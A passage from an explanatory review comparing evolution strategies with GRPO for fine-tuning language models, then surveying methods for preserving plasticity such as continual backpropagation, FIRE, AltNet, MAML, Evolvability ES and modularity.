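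Ng and Kinjo claim that machine learning has no analogue of cryptic genetic variation. They reason that developers tend to remove weights that do not improve performance, to simplify the model and make its predictions more robust.

Developers can prune weights, but ordinary fine-tuning removes little. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight keeps 99.9% of its size after 1,000 steps. The residue Huang and colleagues found also differs between models in a way their safety scores don't show, because models with the same score relearned a disposition at different speeds.

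Waddington's flies differed from one another, so he could choose which to breed from. A single model has hidden properties, but there is no variation in them to select from. Fine-tuned copies of the model might differ in these properties, but a company that trains only one copy further makes no use of those differences.

### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Language models offer a direct test of random trials against computed gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to train models with up to 8 billion weights. At each step, their program scores 30 copies of the model, each with different random noise added to all its weights. It rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and changes the central model by

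Δθ = α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n ε_n

Here Z_n is the rescaled score of copy n, ε_n is its noise, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. With two copies, the better one scores +1 and the worse one −1. If their noise on some weight was 0.8 and −0.4, that weight rises by α × (0.8 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.6α.

The program then removes the noise and makes new copies for the next step. It keeps no lasting population, so no lineages compete and no variation builds up or runs out. It supplies V anew at each step, with the same variance for every weight. On average, the central model follows the gradient of the reward averaged over the noise. A comparison with GRPO therefore provides little evidence about standing variation or selection among lineages.

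Qiu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. The population of 30 was surprisingly small, since earlier versions of the method had used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same evolution strategies (ES) program, also with 30 copies, but a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two models on 200 examples from each of four tasks. The table gives each method's best accuracy in per cent.

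| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO did better than evolution strategies in every case except Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the gaps were 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown the Llama model scored 22 points lower with evolution strategies.

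Much of the disagreement comes from how well GRPO worked. On Countdown, the small Llama model reached about the same accuracy with evolution strategies in both studies, 16.8% and 15.2%. With GRPO it reached at most 14.5% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 37.6% in Abdi and colleagues' later one. Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model, so a lack of tuning doesn't fully explain their low figures. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in implementation, settings or evaluation.

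The study also measured forgetting by testing the Qwen model on HellaSwag, an older task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, while the model learned Countdown. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. This test covered only one model, one new task and one old task.

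### Drift in directions that do not matter

Hoy and colleagues explain why the weights move so far. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the reward. A gradient method stays still in these directions because the slope there is zero. Evolution strategies move along them at random, since the average of 30 random changes is rarely exactly zero. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

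α² T d / N

For an α of 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the predicted squared distance is 7,500, which gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps, the formula predicts 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Four times as many copies would halve the distance. GRPO moved the weights by 1.0 and 1.8 at the same two stages of training. A population drifts in the way the formula describes, because the average of N randomly chosen parents differs by chance from the average of their generation.

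The drift can also explain why the old ability kept declining after the new task was learned. Rescaling gives the scores the same spread at every step, even if the copies barely differ in quality, so the random movement doesn't shrink as learning slows. If the old task's loss curves upwards around the starting weights, movement in either direction raises it. The average loss on the old task therefore rises even though the random changes to the weights cancel out over many runs. Whitelam and colleagues' equivalence on average is therefore compatible with more forgetting in every single run.

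Hoy and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and trained it with evolution strategies for 100 or 300 steps. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after training on one task.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
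| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

When the model learned the four tasks in a row, 300 steps per task clearly damaged the earlier ones, although a developer who looked only at the scores above would choose that setting. With 100 steps per task, the earlier tasks held up much better, but MMLU still fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. Scores on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Evolution strategies did worse in a single run with a Llama model, where Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% while the model learned the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose slightly.

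Ba and colleagues dispute that large drift must cause forgetting. In their four models, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training data mostly did not decline. Resetting the many small weight changes to zero kept most of the gains on the trained task, which fits the idea that much of the drift has no effect.

They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to over-fitting on a small training set. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because they also used different models and different old tasks, and the drift relative to GRPO was much smaller. Hoy and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples per task, but in their experiments the number of steps made a clear difference. An experiment could settle this by varying training set size and the number of steps separately, testing on HellaSwag and MMLU each time.

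### How thirty copies can guide billions of weights

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that evolution strategies move a model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from similar geometry that applying evolution strategies directly to large language models is ineffective and unstable, and argues for searching a much smaller space that contains the useful directions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* argues that the direct method can still work because the random movement does little harm as long as it is too small for the curvature of the reward to matter much.

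For a small random movement, the expected rise in loss per step is about

½ · (α² / N) · (sum of the curvatures)

With Hoy and colleagues' settings, α²/N is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. If 10,000 directions had a curvature of 1 and all others were flat, the noise would worsen the objective by only 0.00009 per step. If all 4 billion directions had a curvature of 1, the noise would worsen it by about 37, far more than a useful step could improve it. The method therefore depends on most directions being nearly flat. That flatness is harmless here, but having too few curved directions can leave a network unable to learn a new task.

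Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies. After 300 updates on GSM8K, using 16 copies instead of 64 reduced the reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

Very small populations can also fail because their scores are rescaled, according to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, so a tiny advantage, perhaps due to chance, changes the weights as much as a large one. Under natural selection, by contrast, a variant with a small advantage spreads more slowly than one with a large advantage.

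### Coverage after random trials

Evolution strategies may also narrow the range of a model's answers less than GRPO does. Ba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and averaged its results over six tasks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) more than evolution strategies did, but it reduced coverage, while evolution strategies improved both. The pattern was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where evolution strategies slightly lowered pass@1 and left pass@32 almost unchanged. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also argues that evolution strategies produce more varied solutions than reinforcement learning.

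Ba and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that the noisy copies succeed on different problems. But the program discards the copies, so the central model benefits only if its own success rates stay close to those of the copies that scored well. Their proof assumes this without showing that it always happens.

Training on noisy copies could also make the central model more tolerant of weight changes, because a model whose noisy copies fail gets a low average reward. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this made a network with about 167,000 weights more robust. If the same happened in language models, evolution strategies might offset some of the growing sensitivity to weight changes that comes with long pre-training. One test would be to train models to the same score with evolution strategies and with gradient updates, add equal noise to their weights, and compare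 how much their older abilities decline.

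## Biological suggestions tried in neural networks

Developers could try three ideas from evolution to keep a network adaptable. They could keep adding random variation, as mutation does in a population. They could select networks for their ability to adapt, much as lineages were selected in the three-year bacterial experiment. They could also keep the parts behind different behaviours separate, so that one can change without disturbing the rest.

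A method that resembles evolution can work for reasons unrelated to evolution. Its inventors may have noticed the resemblance only afterwards, and a simpler cause, such as smaller weights, may explain the result just as well.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network has small random weights, so its units respond to different things. Ordinary training supplies this variety only once, at the start. Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to keep supplying it. After every gradient step, the program does three things in each layer:

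1. It updates a score for how useful each unit is.
2. It exempts recently replaced units, which have had little time to learn.
3. It replaces the least useful of the other units, at a very low average rate.

The score is a running average:

u(new) = 0.99 u(old) + 0.01 |h| Σ |w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. If a unit's output drops to zero and stays there, it contributes nothing, and its score falls to 37% of its old value in 100 steps.

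To replace a unit, the program draws new incoming weights from the distribution it used at the start of training and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's answers at first. Its score is also zero, so the program would soon replace it again if new units were not exempt from replacement for a set number of steps. The exemption lasted 100 steps in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in the experiment with a growing set of image classes. In the experiment with growing classes, the program replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

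Removing the old unit can still slightly change the network's outputs. Dohare and colleagues compensated for this in their 2023 version of the method by adding the unit's average contribution to the biases of the units it fed. That version also gave lower scores to units with large incoming weights, because such units change more slowly.

### Results against ordinary training

On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation kept the network learning well for 5,000 tasks. The network's final accuracy was only slightly better than a fresh network's, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. It had therefore kept some benefit from earlier learning, which a full reset would have erased.

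The method also removed the 5% shortfall in the growing set of image classes. With it, the simulated walking robot, whose performance collapsed under ordinary training, kept improving for all 50 million steps. In the robot experiments, Dohare and colleagues always added a small penalty on large weights, because otherwise the results depended heavily on the settings. On its own, the penalty had to be ten times as strong to prevent the collapse, and at that strength it kept the robot from finding better ways to walk.

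These were small networks. The robot's had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the ImageNet network had six layers in total.

The shuffled-digit experiment gives the best evidence on whether smaller weights are a sufficient explanation. It ran for 800 tasks and included shrink-and-perturb, Ash and Adams's method of slightly shrinking all the weights and adding random noise.

| Method | Limits weight growth | Source of randomness | Loss of plasticity |
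|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | None added | Clear |
| Penalty on large weights | Yes | None added | Reduced |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Yes | Noise in every weight | Almost none |
| Continual backpropagation | Yes | New weights for the least useful units | None |
| Dropout | No | Random units switched off for one step | Worse than ordinary training |

Shrink-and-perturb is essentially the penalty on large weights plus noise. It worked better than the penalty alone, which suggests that noise helps beyond keeping the weights small. But dropout is also random and made matters worse, so randomness alone is not enough. Dropout only switches units off temporarily and doesn't give them new weights.

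The benefit of noise also depended on the problem. The penalty alone preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, and shrink-and-perturb was not much better than the penalty on the walking robot.

### What resets cost in stability

Continual backpropagation measures a unit's usefulness only on current data. A unit needed for an old task may score low during a new one, and the program may replace it. Dohare and colleagues say the method does not address forgetting, and suggest a score that also reflects older data as a possible remedy.

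Another method, ReDo, resets dormant units. In a preliminary test on the walking robot, Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings for it. Even with the best combination, performance declined over time and was worse than with the weight penalty alone. However, they ran ReDo with a penalty only a tenth as strong as the one that worked by itself, so the test does not compare the two methods on equal terms.

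Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight, including those that old abilities depend on. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse in the digit experiment, and too little had no effect.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, describe this as a general dilemma, since gentle resets don't restore plasticity and strong ones erase useful knowledge. Their solution contains no randomness. For each layer's weight matrix W, their method finds the closest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

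W(new) = W (WᵀW)^(−1/2)

If a layer stretches one input pattern to four times its size and shrinks another to a quarter, the method resets both factors to 1 but keeps the patterns. The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. Han, Park and colleagues report that the method gave better results than ordinary training or standard resets in image recognition, language and reinforcement learning.

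This result weakens the case for random variation. Dohare and colleagues had concluded that sustained learning needs "a random, non-gradient component", but this method is non-gradient without being random. It may not fully replace noise, though, because if two units have identical incoming weights, Han, Park and colleagues' iterative procedure leaves them identical, whereas noise would separate them. They also applied it only when new data arrived, or once halfway through training in reinforcement learning, so their experiments aren't comparable to training on thousands of tasks in a row.

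The most drastic option is to reset the whole network and train it again on stored experience. Performance drops after each reset, which could be dangerous for a robot in use. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid most of this drop by alternating between two networks. One controls the robot while the other learns from its recorded experience. At fixed intervals, the program switches control to the trained network and resets the other, so a freshly reset network never controls the robot.

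The table compares this method, AltNet, with others on four simulated control tasks. It gives the average area under the performance curve, where higher is better. With more updates per step, the network trains more often on the same experience.

| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 430 | 409 |
| Full resets of one network | 467 | 565 |
| Several networks, reset in turn | 510 | 585 |
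| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Two half-sized networks did almost as well as two full-sized ones, so the advantage did not come from having more weights. The results fit the explanation that fresh weights learn better and a trained substitute prevents the drop. However, the method needs enough stored experience to train a fresh network to an adequate level. For a large language model, that would mean repeating pre-training.

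### Where the idea of renewal came from

Continual backpropagation combines variation and selection, but Dohare and colleagues trace it to earlier programs that generate and test features, going back to Selfridge's Pandemonium in 1959. They describe the method as "reminiscent of" trial and error in evolution and behaviour. The biological comparison is therefore mainly an interpretation, and their experiments do not test it against other explanations.

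The method also lacks heredity. A replacement unit gets new incoming weights, while a new organism inherits most of its genes from a successful parent. A closer imitation of evolution would replace a useless unit with a mutated copy of a useful one. That might work worse, because near-duplicate units add few independent features. Comparing the two versions would show whether inheritance helps or the network only needs fresh units.

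### Renewal in language models

Han, Park and colleagues tested their method on a language model with about 100 million weights. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. The method did better than ordinary training and standard resets. But the data changed only once and the old text remained in the mixture, so the test provides little evidence about plasticity over many rounds or about forgetting.

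According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a method for preserving both plasticity and old abilities in language models with more than a billion weights. Cho's team used only eight tasks, which Hernandez-Garcia's team thinks may be too few to show when plasticity loss begins. In the Hernandez-Garcia team's own experiment, most of the models took more than eight tasks to start declining. Hernandez-Garcia's team names unit resets, shrink-and-perturb and stronger weight decay as possible remedies but tested none of them.

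Dohare and colleagues expect their method to bring only a small benefit in ordinary fine-tuning, because a model goes through only a few rounds of fine-tuning. By this reasoning, the method would help more in very long pre-training or in a model that a developer keeps updating for years.

### Training a starting point that adapts

Unlike natural selection, a training program can look ahead, simulating the next round of learning and adjusting the network accordingly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced one such method, MAML, which is a form of meta-learning (training a system to learn well).

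The program draws a batch of tasks and takes a trial gradient step on each, always from the same starting weights θ:

θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

L_i is the loss on task i, and α is the learning rate for the trial step. The program then measures the loss of each adapted network on new examples from its task and changes the starting weights to lower the total:

minimise Σ L_i(θ_i)

A network with one weight shows how this differs from ordinary training. Let the losses on two tasks be

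L_A = 0.5 θ² and L_B = 0.05 (θ − 10)²

With α at 0.9, a trial step moves the weight 90% of the way to 0, the best weight for task A, but only 9% of the way to 10, the best weight for task B.

| Training goal | Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss now | 0.91 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Low loss after one step | 8.92 | 39.9 | 0.45 |

MAML sets the starting weight close to the best one for task B, because the network can learn task A quickly from almost any starting weight. The network then performs far worse before further training but far better after it.

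Finn and colleagues report the best results at the time on two tests of learning image classes from a few examples. Their method also sped up later reinforcement learning. The method requires extra computation because it has to calculate how a change in the starting weights alters the result of the trial step.

The method prepares a network for tasks like those in its training. Dohare and colleagues object that a system that learns throughout its life cannot rely on this preparation, because the range of tasks it meets can change. The experiments also do not show whether the network would still adapt quickly after hundreds of further rounds. It might not, because ordinary gradient steps would move it away from its chosen starting point.

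Finn and colleagues describe their method, MAML, as making the loss on new tasks sensitive to small changes in the weights. Sensitivity also makes heavily pre-trained language models fragile. It helps adaptation if small changes improve the new task, but the same changes may damage old abilities, and the MAML objective doesn't account for those abilities unless the developer adds a term for them.

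MAML came from research on learning to learn, not from biology. Its success is easy to explain without evolution, because MAML directly optimises performance after a gradient step.

### Rewarding diversity among mutated copies

In *Evolvability ES*, Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019) train a network directly for evolvability, a biological idea they define as an individual's tendency to produce offspring with varied phenotypes. Like the evolution strategies used for fine-tuning, their program tests many randomly mutated copies of a central network. But it moves the central network towards weights whose mutated copies behave more differently from one another, rather than towards weights that score well.

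One version of the method maximises the variance of behaviour:

J(θ) = Σ_j E[ (B_j − μ_j)² ]

B_j is one measure of a copy's behaviour, such as how far a robot walks to the right, and μ_j is the average of B_j over the copies. If two copies walk 10 metres left and two walk 10 metres right, the average is 0 and the variance is 100. If all four walk 10 metres right, the variance is 0. The other version maximises the entropy of the behaviours.

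They tested both versions on a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, using a network of 74,246 weights and 10,000 copies per generation. About half of all mutations made the robot run left, and the rest right. On average, the copies travelled 92% to 94% as far as those trained only for distance. On a four-legged robot with a network of 75,272 weights, mutated copies walked in nearly every direction and travelled 83% to 85% as far as those trained only for distance.

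Gajewski and colleagues then compared their method with MAML on the two-legged robot. Their method adapted to a direction by making 40 mutated copies of the network and keeping the best, while the MAML network took a gradient step. Over 12 runs, the entropy version of their method walked significantly further than MAML, and the variance version did about as well as MAML. When they randomly mutated the MAML networks, the movement was less varied. Even in the same robot, then, a network that adapts well by gradient steps does not necessarily produce useful variation under mutation.

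In a further test, the trained four-legged robots learned to walk in one chosen direction faster than robots that started from random weights. This is a weak comparison, because the trained robots could already walk. A fairer comparison would have used robots trained to walk in a different direction.

The biological idea predicted that the networks would adapt faster, which makes the case for its usefulness stronger than it is for continual backpropagation. But the experimenters chose to diversify the robots' final positions and then tested the robots on reaching particular positions. The success shows that small mutations to one network can produce many behaviours, but not that diversity in one kind of behaviour prepares a network for an unrelated task.

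Both networks were tiny. The smallest model in the multilingual experiment has 5 million weights, more than 60 times as many as either. The program would also need a measure of behaviour that matters for a language model's future training, and varied sentences are easier to produce than varied abilities.

### Keeping parts separate

A system is modular if different parts handle different functions and have few connections between them. Suppose one unit with the output h affects two behaviours, A and B, through the scores

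s_A = a·h and s_B = b·h

Suppose behaviours A and B share a unit whose single input is fixed at 1. Its incoming weight is 1, as are its outgoing weights, a to output s_A and b to output s_B. A small gradient step that raises s_A by 0.1 also raises s_B by 0.05, because half of the increase in s_A comes from the shared incoming weight. If A and B use separate units, s_B does not change. This modularity makes the neural tangent kernel entry between the two behaviours zero.

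Complete separation also prevents learning about A from helping with B. In the multilingual experiment, it would have removed the early benefit of other languages for learning Vietnamese. Modularity doesn't keep each module plastic either, since its units can still become inactive and its weights can still grow. Its main advantage is stability, although that may let a developer make larger updates to one module without damaging the others.

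Kouvaris and colleagues' small model of evolution supports the idea, since removing weak links between body parts helped the network reach new targets. But the penalty that removed the links came from machine learning, so in this case the idea went from neural networks to biology. Gajewski and colleagues note that changing environments may have a similar effect. If goals keep changing one part at a time, selection may favour individuals that can adapt one part at a time.

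Some learning programs add a new subnetwork for every task. This protects the old parts, but Dohare and colleagues point out that the memory these methods need has no upper limit. Any success in learning the new task may come from the fresh weights rather than from the separation. Adding the same number of new units, fully connected to the old network, would test this.

In the compassion experiment by Seawell and colleagues, training a large language model on programming hardly affected its answers about animals. This hints at partial separation, but it could also happen without separate modules.

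Developers can also keep new learning separate from old by freezing a language model and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is active, however, its effects pass through the same later layers that the model's other behaviours depend on, so an adapter trained to remove one habit can still alter others. Over many rounds of training, the developer must either store a growing number of adapters or merge them into the model's weights, which ends the separation.
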